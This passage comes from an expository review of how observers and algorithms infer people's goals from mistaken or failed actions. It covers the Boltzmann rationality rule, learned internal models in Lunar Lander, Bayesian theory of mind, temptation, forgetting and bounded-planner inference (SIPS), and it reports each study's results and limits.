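The forward model, the first term on the right, is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. Once the observer knows what somebody tried to do, whether it worked adds no information about the goal. An adult who aims a stick at a button and misses therefore provides the same evidence as one who hits it. This lets an observer infer goals from failed attempts, but only if the observer can recognise the attempted action, which is often hard.

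The aliens in the mazes always moved as they chose to, so any randomness was in the choice. In the simulation by Rao and colleagues, the movement itself can go wrong, so an agent that tries to step east occasionally ends up to the west.

Their simulated imitator watched a teacher walk to three different goals in a maze of 20 by 20 squares, seeing one or two routes to each. It counted how often the teacher took each action in each square and used these frequencies for P(action | state, goal). It then watched a new route of 85 steps. Averaged over groups of about eight steps, its estimates favoured the correct goal everywhere except at the very start. However, that goal also had the highest prior, which made the task easier. The imitator also had no data on squares the teacher had not visited, so it treated all actions there as equally likely. The Boltzmann rule avoids this weakness because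 it derives the probabilities from the layout of the maze instead of from examples.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the maze does not explain how infants understand failed attempts. They suggest that an infant who has pulled other things apart can predict that pulling on both ends of a dumbbell will probably separate it, and takes this predicted result to be the adult's goal. They suppose, in keeping with Meltzoff's "like me" idea, that the infant does not apply this model to a machine. This supposition describes the result more than it explains it. In *Imitation and Other Minds*, Meltzoff (2005) reports that infants did pull the dumbbell apart after seeing the machine succeed, so they can learn something from machines.

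Meltzoff also gave 18-month-olds a dumbbell too big for their hands. After watching an adult fail to pull it apart, they tried methods of their own, such as gripping one end between their knees. Robots face a similar problem because their bodies differ from those of the people they learn from. Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, gave a robot arm three toy foods and had it try each of its actions ten times from each starting position. A person then moved a toy, and the robot inferred where the person wanted it and chose its own way to move it there.

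This works better than copying. If the person picked up the pear and put it down elsewhere, a robot that copied the method would succeed 22.5% of the time, while one that chose its own best method would succeed 67.5% of the time. If the second robot also asked a person for help whenever it expected to fail more often than not, its rate would rise to 82.5%. Chung and colleagues calculated these rates from the probabilities the robot had learned, so they are not counts of actual successes. The robot inferred the correct goal in every case, but the person had achieved the goal every time. The robot saw only where each toy started and finished, so if someone had knocked the pear off the table by accident, it would probably have concluded that they wanted the pear off the table.

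### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose the woman in the corridor steps out of a lift, turns the wrong way and takes four steps to the left before she notices. An observer using the Boltzmann rule with a β of 2 counts these as four separate pieces of evidence, and the odds on the left-hand exit rise to exp(8), or about 3,000 to 1. But she made only one mistake, the wrong turn, and all four steps followed from it. If the observer counted them as one piece of evidence, the odds would be 7.4 to 1, and a little knowledge of where she works could outweigh them.

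Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that the rule models real people poorly because it ignores such dependencies between one action and the next. They assign probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, and better policies get higher probabilities. After watching someone for a while, the observer learns which policy that person seems to follow, including any habitual mistakes. The calculation is much harder, though, because there are infinitely many policies to consider. Their method also predicts behaviour from a known reward function, so an observer who wanted to infer the goal would have to repeat the calculation for each candidate goal.

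The rule also makes serious errors extremely rare. If the man who went out for a newspaper would lose ten units by leaving his keys behind, and β is 2, he is exp(20) times as likely to take them as to leave them, so he should lock himself out about twice in a billion trips. In the earlier example, one person in 1,000 wanted to leave the keys inside. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would therefore favour the explanation that he left them on purpose by nearly 500,000 to 1, which is hardly better than assuming that people never err.

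Lowering β does not solve the problem, because no single value describes someone who walks straight to the newsagent's but forgets his keys. The observer would have to reduce β to about 0.53 to make lockouts as common as in that example (5 in 1,000). At that value, the man would also choose the worse of two options 37% of the time when the better one was worth one unit more.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes letting β vary from one state to another. The observer could then expect the man to be careless at his front door and careful in the street. The lockout would be less surprising, but the observer would also expect every other error at the door more often, including ones that nobody makes. Any other mistake there that lost him ten units would seem just as likely as the lockout.

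Real errors are more specific than random slips. Norman drove home instead of to the fish shop because the routes were similar, and he would have been much less likely to end up at a random address the same distance away. *Limited or Biased* distinguishes random errors from biased behaviour, which departs systematically from the best action. An observer cannot predict the direction of a bias by changing the amount of noise they assume.

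Even the way the observer lists the options can change the answer. If a man is equally happy to leave by the left or the right, the rule gives each a probability of 50%. If the observer counts two identical doors on the left separately, the probability that he goes left rises to 67%, though nothing about the man has changed. This happens because the rule follows a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which keeps the odds between any two options the same, whatever else is available. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites the economist Gérard Debreu on this principle but mistakenly says the rule violates it.

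### Why researchers still use the rule

Applying the rule to a large problem takes a lot of computation because the observer needs the value of every action in every relevant state, calculated separately for each goal. This is easy for three goals on a grid of 153 squares. Baker and colleagues point out that exact planning becomes intractable once the observer must also account for what the agent does and does not know.

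The rule assumes that the person has done this computation too. In effect, it treats anyone who errs as having found the best action and then failed to take it. This describes a slip of the hand reasonably well, but it poorly describes a chess player who loses because she never saw the winning move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that a model in which people plan only part of the way to their goal did better.

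Researchers keep using the rule partly because it is easy to work with. It has one parameter, and it never gives an action zero probability. The observer can also keep a running score for each goal and update it after every action.

There is also a theoretical argument for the Boltzmann rule. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Ortega and Braun (2013) on agents that need effort to find out which actions are good. If an agent starts out indifferent between its options and can make only a limited effort, the Boltzmann rule is its best policy, and β reflects that limit. This makes the errors look less arbitrary, but it does not explain why people who think too little tend to overlook the same things.

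Two papers from 2026 still use the rule. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) apply it to everyday stories, such as two people biting into the same burrito. A language model generates a few alternatives, usually two to four, to what the pair did and rates each one for effort, risk and how well it satisfies their desire. This avoids computing over every possible action. The rule then gives the probability of what they did, and Bayes' rule converts this into an estimate of how much they wanted the food or how close they are. Biting into the same burrito is weaker evidence of intimacy if the nearest knife is far away, because cutting the burrito would take more effort.

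Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions correlated with human judgements at about 0.99, but Chen and colleagues adjusted how it weighted the alternatives for some judgements after seeing where its predictions were wrong. They also fixed β at 1, since doubling it affects behaviour in the same way as doubling every cost and reward. The people in the stories chose deliberately and made no mistakes, so these results, like those from the mazes, hardly test the rule as a model of error.

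*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the rule for a different purpose. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI system that tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of goals, without inferring which goals they have. In one example, the system decides how many options to offer a Boltzmann-rational person. More options allow for more goals but also give the person more ways to choose wrongly. With a β of 2 and Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings, the best number is about six, and the person would then pick the option they wanted only about 60% of the time.

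In another example, Heitzig and Potham replace the Boltzmann rule with a fixed error rate, so that people are as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and are in no great hurry, the system should ask them to confirm each order once before acting on it.

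## Mistakes from a false picture of the world

A woman is steering a toy boat across a foggy pond with a jetty at each end. Her remote control has left and right buttons. She wants to reach the jetty on the right, so she presses the right button, but somebody has swapped the wires inside the remote and the boat moves left. Her mistake comes from a false belief about the remote, not a slip of the hand.

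An observer on the bank knows about the wires and, unlike the woman, can see the boat. If the observer assumes that she knows about the wires too, they would naturally conclude that she wants the left-hand jetty. With the same β and values as in the corridor example, three presses make the odds in favor of that jetty about 400 to 1, and every further press multiplies them by 7.4. Allowing for random slips does not correct the mistake, because her presses are deliberate.

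The observer could consider what she believes as well as what she wants. She might want the left-hand jetty and know about the wires, or she might want the right-hand jetty and have the buttons the wrong way round. But both explanations give every press the same probability, so her presses can never change the odds between them. If the observer initially thinks 1 person in 100 would have the buttons the wrong way round, the odds will be 99 to 1 in favour of the left-hand jetty, which is the wrong one, and will still be 99 to 1 after 300 presses.

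A practice run can break the tie. The observer asks her to send the boat to the left-hand jetty, so her goal is known. If she knows about the wires, she will press the right button 88% of the time, and if she doesn't, she will press the left button 88% of the time. Suppose she presses the left button five times in a row. The odds that she is mistaken go from 99 to 1 against to about 220 to 1 in favour. When she goes back to steering where she likes and presses the right button, the observer can tell that she is trying to reach the right-hand jetty, unless she has since found out about the wires.

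### Learning a person's internal model

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this procedure into an algorithm. They assume that people act almost optimally according to their internal model, meaning their beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked appropriately for the road they thought they were on.

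An observer cannot learn someone's internal model by recording what each action does, because that only reveals how the boat really responds. The outcome the woman expected never happened, so the observer has to work it out from her choice of button. Reddy and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, with β fixed at 1, to turn the value Q(s, a) of each action into its probability, P(a | s). The values also have to fit together, and this is where the internal model comes in:

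Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) over the next states s′ that the person expects

V(s) = the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over every available action b

Here R is the reward for the step, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and V is the value of being in a state, which is roughly the value of the best action there. Under the soft Bellman equation, which combines these terms, the value of an action must match what the person expects to gain from it, given where they think it leads. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real effects of each action to solve for R. Reddy and colleagues already know R for the practice tasks, so they solve for the effects the person expects.

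An observer could do this by guessing an internal model, solving the whole planning problem and checking the result against the person's actions, but would then have to solve it again for every new guess. Reddy and colleagues adjust the values and the internal model at the same time, to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = the sum of −log P(a | s) over the observed actions + (ρ ÷ 2) × the sum of δ(s, a)² over all states and actions

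The first part is large when the values make the person's actions improbable. In the second part, δ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, so this part is large when the values are inconsistent with the internal model. ρ sets the weight given to these gaps. Without the second part, the algorithm could fit the actions perfectly without learning anything about what the person believes. Each practice task has its own values because its goal is different, but all the tasks share one internal model.

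One practice task is not enough, because if the woman only ever steers to the left-hand jetty, the algorithm may infer an internal model in which every button takes the boat straight there. Adding tasks with other goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model so that a person can expect only effects that some available action really has. This suits swapped buttons, because the woman is right about what the boat can do and wrong only about which button does it. It would not suit someone who expects the boat to stop immediately when she lets go, if no action has that effect.

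### Tests with simulated users

Researchers choose what simulated users believe, so anyone can check whether the algorithm finds those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues began with a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One user had scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Another user's controls were scrambled differently in different parts of the grid, so that "left" might move them down in the top half and right in the bottom half. Both users chose moves that made sense for the controls they thought they had.

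The algorithm received 1,000 attempts at each practice task. Its estimate of the internal model became more accurate with more tasks, and it did much better when the scrambling was the same everywhere. The restriction to real effects helped in that case but had mixed results when the scrambling varied from place to place.

Another simulated user had a more natural misconception. Reddy and colleagues cite Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981), who found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. This user moved a weight across a square with arrow keys, believing that each key set the weight's speed and that the weight would stop when the key was released. The keys actually accelerated the weight, which kept moving after they were released, so it swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly recovered both of the user's errors, ignoring inertia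 and misunderstanding what the keys controlled.

Only one of the experiments tested whether this helps an observer infer what somebody wants. On the grid with uniformly scrambled controls, Reddy and colleagues ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm twice. It failed to learn the reward function when it assumed that the user understood the controls, but learned an accurate one when it used the internal model from the practice tasks. They judged accuracy by how much of the true reward an agent could collect by following the learned reward function.

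### Doing what the person expected

The same paper uses the internal model to help people while they act. When the woman presses the right button, the internal model predicts that she expects the boat to go right, so the assistant sends the signal that actually moves it right. More precisely, it picks the action whose real effects are most similar to those she expected from hers. This works one step at a time and doesn't require knowing which jetty she wants.

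But the assistant has to be right about her beliefs. If she had known about the wires all along, its correction would give her the other button's result instead of the one she wanted.

Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each a separate practice task. After a short warm-up, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, with the order varying between players.

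To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm searched only 100 random versions of the game's physics for those in which the players' actions would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The players had acted as though the game were slower and its gravity weaker than they really were, and they often crashed.

With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, switching quickly between thrusters to keep it steady. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

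| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows fit the theory well. The assistant replaced players' commands with its own, yet players felt much more strongly that the game was doing what they intended. Their sense that the game was carrying out their actions did not change significantly.

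Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that they had found the players' real beliefs. But a slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land, including someone who understands the physics perfectly but can't react in time. They concede something similar in an appendix, where they suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less work. The assistance would help just as much in that case, but the players' mistake would not come from a false belief.

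The researchers trained each player's assistant on earlier players' games, not the player's own. They then checked that the player's own games led to the same internal model. The players all seem to have misjudged the game in much the same way.

### Known goals and fixed beliefs

In one of the three reviews NIPS published of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), the reviewer asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a known reward function outside a video game. Reddy and colleagues reply in a footnote that the algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the internal model too hard to learn.

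How much this matters depends on the application. Someone with a new robotic arm can spend ten minutes moving it to marked spots to show how they expect it to move, but no similar exercise would show whether a man thinks his keys are in his pocket.

Sometimes an observer knows the goal without having to set one. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Anderson and colleagues counted a won game as 1 and a lost game as 0, and restricted the form the players' beliefs could take. This let them estimate how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances.

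The same reviewer pointed out that the method cannot handle beliefs that change. Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it unintuitive. This seems fair for Lunar Lander, where the players kept crashing after a warm-up. It would be a poor assumption about the woman with the boat once the fog had lifted, because she would see the boat go the wrong way and soon work out that the buttons are back to front.

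Another reviewer wanted a better way to combine false beliefs with other causes of mistakes, since the method attributes nearly all mistakes to the internal model. This reviewer also noted that much of the paper is about inferring goals while the experiment with people is about assistance, and suggested having players do a different task in the game, such as hovering. The published paper has no such experiment, so its only evidence that the method helps infer goals comes from simulated users.

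The remaining reviewer thought the algorithm should learn rewards and beliefs together, because people who misunderstand how something works may also change what they try to do with it. In the published paper's test of this on the grid, an algorithm that estimated both at once did better than chance but much worse than one that had learned the internal model from practice tasks. Reddy and colleagues relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's general argument that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

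### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Behaviour contains too little information to determine every belief and every reward. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the size of this gap. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, 147 numbers fully describe how someone behaves, but it takes 9,752 to fully describe their rewards, their patience and their beliefs about where each move leads.

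An observer therefore has to rule out most of the possibilities in advance. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the jetty example, it would lead an observer to infer the wrong jetty as the goal.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, make the weaker assumption that an animal understands how its task works but may have some of the numbers wrong, and that it acts almost optimally given the numbers it believes. They then estimate both those numbers and the animal's rewards from the same behaviour, without any practice tasks.

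Their example is an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can rest between the boxes, walk to one or press a button to open it. It gains 1 for finding food and 0.2 for resting, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button and 0.2 for each step.

Wu and colleagues simulated an animal that was wrong about all of this except its own costs and rewards. For example, food appeared in the first box with a probability of 0.15 per time step, but the animal believed the probability was 0.2. It also thought that food vanished about twice as fast as it really did and that the lights were more reliable than they were. Its choices would have looked slightly foolish to anyone who knew the true numbers.

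The observer sees what the animal sees and does, but not what it believes about the boxes. The algorithm therefore uses its current estimates of the animal's assumptions and rewards to infer what the animal probably believed at each point, then adjusts the estimates to make the animal's actions more likely given those beliefs, and repeats. After 5,000 time steps, it had recovered the animal's assumptions and rewards.

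This worked where joint estimation on the grid had done badly, possibly because there was much less to estimate. Wu and colleagues had nine unknown numbers, and different numbers affect behaviour in different ways. An animal that dislikes walking makes fewer trips whatever colour the lights are, while one that trusts the lights too much changes its plans whenever they change colour. In the boat example, a false belief and a different goal have the same effect.

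The animal in this test was also simulated, and it behaved as the algorithm assumed apart from occasional random choices. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* applies the method to neural activity as well as behaviour, but the results in its abstract also come from simulated agents. Real animals may misunderstand how a task works, and then no choice of parameter values will describe their beliefs.

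### False beliefs about where things are

A person can know how their actions work and still be wrong about what is around the corner. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) models how people infer someone's beliefs about their surroundings together with their desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tests the idea in detail.

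In their main example, a hungry student comes out of his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer one. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the other space, where the Lebanese truck is parked, and then goes back to the Korean truck.

Most people easily conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although the scene contains no Mexican truck. An observer who considered only the things present as possible goals could not reach this conclusion.

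The model follows the student's reasoning in three steps. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, he updates his beliefs accordingly, and he chooses his next move by the Boltzmann rule, with a small cost for every step. The observer runs all of this in reverse:

P(beliefs, desires, what he saw, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | what he saw, old belief) × P(what he saw | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

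He walked past the Korean truck and then turned back from the Lebanese one, which suggests that he was hoping for something better than Korean food and that it wasn't Lebanese food. The trip would have been a waste of effort if he had been sure the far space was empty, so he probably believed the Mexican truck was there.

Sixteen participants watched animations like this one and rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had believed at first about the far space. Baker and colleagues compared the participants' average ratings with the predictions of four models across 73 scenarios. The table gives the correlations.

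| Model | What he wanted | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes he knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second row matters most for failed attempts. A model with no room for false beliefs was useless for predicting what participants thought the student believed, as one would expect, but it was also worse at predicting what they thought he wanted. The model based on direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but Baker and colleagues had fitted ten separate weights to the participants' answers to get this result, and the movement model did worst of all on desires.

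In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants which food the person preferred but not where the food carts were, and asked them to work out the locations from the way the person searched. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumes true beliefs. As with the practice runs on the pond, observers who knew the goal could work out something else, in this case what the person had seen.

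Baker and colleagues produced 78 scenarios for the first experiment but left out five in which no rational person would have behaved as the student did. The results therefore show how people explain sensible behaviour based on a false belief, but not how they explain the behaviour of someone who is both mistaken and careless.

### Ignorance and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, combined false beliefs with another source of error, the tendency to value a reward much more when it is close. In the model they use, a reward d days away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for about $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives,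 the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues imagine two people who both want to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes in when she reaches it. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's error is partly a false belief about herself, because she set out expecting to walk past the shop.

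Beth's detour might have a different explanation, because it also leads past a noodle shop that is closed. If Beth did not know it was closed, she may have been going there for noodles and settled for the café when she found the door locked. Evans and colleagues model preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. In their model, Beth's route suggests that she likes noodles only if she thought the shop was open.

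People reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues told 120 participants that the person knew all about the restaurants and showed them earlier trips on which the person had chosen the café. These participants preferred explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people saw similar routes without this information and wrote their own explanations, which cited ignorance and simple preference more often than temptation. Some suggested that Alice had not known about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, while others thought Beth had expected the noodle shop to be open. The model's three most plausible explanations for each route matched the participants'.

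The researchers also showed 50 people three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once, by the long way round. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so too. Evans and colleagues point out that a model that didn't account for temptation would infer a preference for doughnuts. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, the participants were roughly evenly split, whereas counting visits would favor doughnuts two to one.

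Alice, Beth and the student looking for lunch are invented, so nobody can check what they really wanted. Agreement with human judgement shows that a model reasons as people do, but it doesn't show that the model's inferences about goals are correct. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for other ways to test such models.

However, they have good reason to worry about leaving out a bias. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that an observer who assumes the wrong model of behaviour will almost always infer an incorrect reward function. The inferred function may be only slightly wrong, but in the doughnut example it would rank the two restaurants in the wrong order.

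### Beliefs distorted by a poor memory

People also form false beliefs because they forget things. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the example of someone who searches several unlikely places for their phone because they have forgotten where they last used it. An observer who knew where the phone was would find the search irrational, but it may be sensible given what the person remembers.

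Zhu and colleagues built a simulated agent that acts almost optimally given what it remembers. It starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object, such as a ball, in a room at the bottom of the T shows which arm holds the reward. The agent should therefore look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing.

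An agent with a perfect memory takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. One with a 40% chance of forgetting stays to look several times. One with a 70% chance sets off, forgets what it saw and goes back to check. One that always forgets at once guesses without looking. The agent that goes back would look indecisive to an observer who assumed it still remembered the object.

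The observer must work out how forgetful the agent is and what it currently remembers. Considering every possible sequence of memories quickly becomes impossible, so Zhu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a limited set of guesses about the rate of forgetting. For each one, it keeps several guesses about what the agent remembers and gives more weight to those that best predict the agent's next move. The algorithm was sometimes slow to distinguish similar rates, such as 0.4 and 0.6, but its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. After 100 steps, it was off by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

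Zhu and colleagues then added an assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen, for a small penalty, or tell it which way to go, for a larger one. The assistant learned not to intervene when agents had good memories and to give moderately forgetful ones a reminder shortly before the turn. It told the most forgetful agents which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder before they could use it. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues' assistant works around a false belief without correcting it.

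This algorithm lets an observer learn more about an agent's beliefs, but it does not infer goals. It was given the fact that the agent wanted the reward, how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, and it was applied only to simulated agents. An observer of a real person might know none of these things. Someone who walks back into a room may have forgotten what they saw there, or they may remember it and have decided that they want something else.

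## Mistakes from not planning far enough ahead

The man who went out for a newspaper locked himself out because he set off before he had finished planning, not because he had any false beliefs about his keys.

The Boltzmann rule describes this kind of mistake poorly, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced it with a bounded planner, an agent that examines only a limited number of possibilities (its search budget) before it acts. An observer using this model can expect people to deliberately choose actions that turn out to defeat their own goals, because those actions looked like progress at the time.

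### How a bounded planner works

The main example is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks around a maze to fetch one of three coloured gems, some of which lie behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that wastes a key may never reach its gem.

Before it moves, the agent draws a search budget at random from a negative binomial distribution. This is equivalent to examining one more possibility with probability q, recording a failure otherwise, and stopping at the rth failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly set q to 0.95 and r to 2, which gives an average budget of 38 possibilities. About 4% of budgets are five or smaller, and about 3% are above 100. The researchers chose this shape because very long plans take too much effort and very short ones are not much use.

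The agent spends its budget on a version of A* search, a standard method for finding routes. A* gives each state a score, f, by adding the cost of getting there to an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The estimate is quick but crude. In the gem puzzle it ignores locked doors. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next, but the bounded planner picks one at random:

P(examine state s next) ∝ exp(−f(s, goal) ÷ γ)

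This resembles the Boltzmann rule, but the randomness affects what the agent thinks about rather than what it does. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the amount of noise. If γ is 0.1, a state that scores one step better than another is about 22,000 times as likely to come next, so the search is almost orderly. If γ is 0.5, it is only 7.4 times as likely.

If the budget runs out before the search reaches the goal, the agent heads for the last state it examined. It follows this partial plan without replanning until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Then it draws a new budget and searches again from its current state.

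Suppose the agent has one key and wants a gem behind two doors. The squares just past the nearer door are close to the gem, so they score well. If the search stops there, the agent will walk to that door and use its key. A longer search would have shown that the agent needed another key first.

Some earlier models of short-sighted people leave out any reward beyond a certain number of steps. That does not work well in this puzzle, because an agent that looks five steps ahead and sees no gem has no reason to go anywhere. The bounded planner's estimate of the remaining distance gives it a direction, even when it cannot plan the whole route.

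### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The observer sees the agent's movements but not its partial plans, and must infer the plans along with the goal. In principle, the observer could consider every series of plans the agent might have made for each goal and add up their probabilities, but there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works with a limited set of guesses instead:

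1. It starts with 10 to 30 guesses for each possible goal, all with equal weight.
2. For each guess, it runs the bounded planner to get a partial plan towards that goal.
3. After each move, it multiplies the weight of every guess by the probability of what it has just observed if that guess were right.
4. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it or has left the states it covers.
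5. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it discards unlikely guesses and duplicates likely ones.

The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives the probability of that goal.

The algorithm allows for some error in its observations, so a slightly wrong guess still gets some weight. But a guess that puts the agent one square away from its true position gets only about 1/3,000 of the weight of a guess with the correct position.

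With so few guesses, the algorithm can easily discard the right one early on. So it can also revise its guesses, either by trying a goal close to the agent's current position or by returning to roughly where a predicted route went wrong and replanning from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found these revisions necessary for badly failed plans, but left them out of their large accuracy tests because they were slow and hard to tune.

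The method saves a lot of work. The gem puzzle has about 100,000 states, but SIPS plans only as far ahead as it estimates the agent has planned. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, says an early insight of the project was that to infer someone's goals, an observer doesn't need to think further ahead than they do.

### The wasted key

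In one puzzle, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. To get there, it should first collect two keys at the bottom of the maze. Instead, it picks up a different key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores the two keys it needs and opens the nearest door on the way to the blue gem. That uses up its only key, and it can no longer reach any gem.

When the agent picks up the key, all three gems are still possible goals under SIPS. SIPS rules out the red gem once the agent has walked past the door to it. At step 19, the agent turns towards the door guarding the blue gem, which becomes the most likely goal. Two steps later, the agent wastes its key on that door, but the estimate doesn't change. Opening the door is a poor way to get the blue gem, but a bounded planner that wanted the gem might still do it.

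Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with two other methods. The Boltzmann baseline settled on the red gem, partly because it gives later rewards less weight. Under its settings, someone five steps from their gem is roughly 1.9 times as likely to step towards it as away from it, but someone 20 steps away is only about 1.1 times as likely. The method therefore predicts that people with distant goals will wander almost at random, and it treats purposeful walking as evidence of a nearby goal. Once the key was gone, its estimates stopped changing because every goal was equally impossible.

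The other method, plan recognition as planning, compares the agent's route with the shortest route to each gem and assumes that the agent can still succeed. It had ruled out the red gem, but after the key was gone it gave all three gems equal probability again. In a similar puzzle, where the agent's mistake left only the yellow gem within reach, the method inferred that the agent had wanted the yellow gem.

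Detours also make goals harder to infer. In another puzzle, the agent picks up one key, opens a door and then turns back for a second key. SIPS first favours the yellow gem but switches to the blue one when the agent turns back. The Boltzmann baseline goes on favouring the yellow gem for some time because, under its assumptions, people often undo their last few steps by accident.

Eight people in a pilot study judged the agent's goal every six steps in ten puzzles, six of which involved detours or failures. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann baseline. The exact figures mean little with so few participants and with puzzles designed to show these mistakes, but the gap is wide.

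### Accuracy, speed and unfamiliar planners

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often SIPS inferred the right goal, this time on computer-generated routes. Some routes were optimal and the rest came from the bounded planner. The tasks were a taxi picking up a passenger, the gem puzzle, stacking lettered blocks into words, and attacks on computer servers. The researchers ran two versions of the Boltzmann baseline. One was given all the routes in advance, which no real observer would have, so that it could concentrate on the states that mattered.

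The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three-quarters of the way through, followed by the average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Baseline that saw the routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gem puzzle | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
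| Block words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the gem puzzle and the server attacks, the ordinary baseline did no better than picking a goal at random, because it had not finished working out which actions were good even after 250,000 rounds of calculation. The taxi task was small enough for the baseline to finish, and there it beat SIPS on accuracy and speed. The running times are only roughly comparable because the researchers wrote the two methods in different programming languages and ran them on different computers. Those differences don't affect the number of states examined, which in the gem puzzle was about 2,100 for SIPS and 250,000 for the baseline.

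The baseline that saw the routes was more accurate than SIPS on every task at this stage. After a quarter of the route in the gem puzzle, however, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the baseline. Plan recognition as planning also beat SIPS in this puzzle when the agent took the best possible route, with a perfect score, but across the tasks it could take up to 30 times as long as SIPS. An observer who only watches competent people therefore has little reason to use a bounded planner.

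The paper's NeurIPS reviewers were more worried about how the researchers had made the routes. One called the test circular, because SIPS was inferring goals from mistakes that its own model of planning had produced. Another pointed out that nobody knows which planning method a real person uses. In response, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on agents whose planning didn't match its model.

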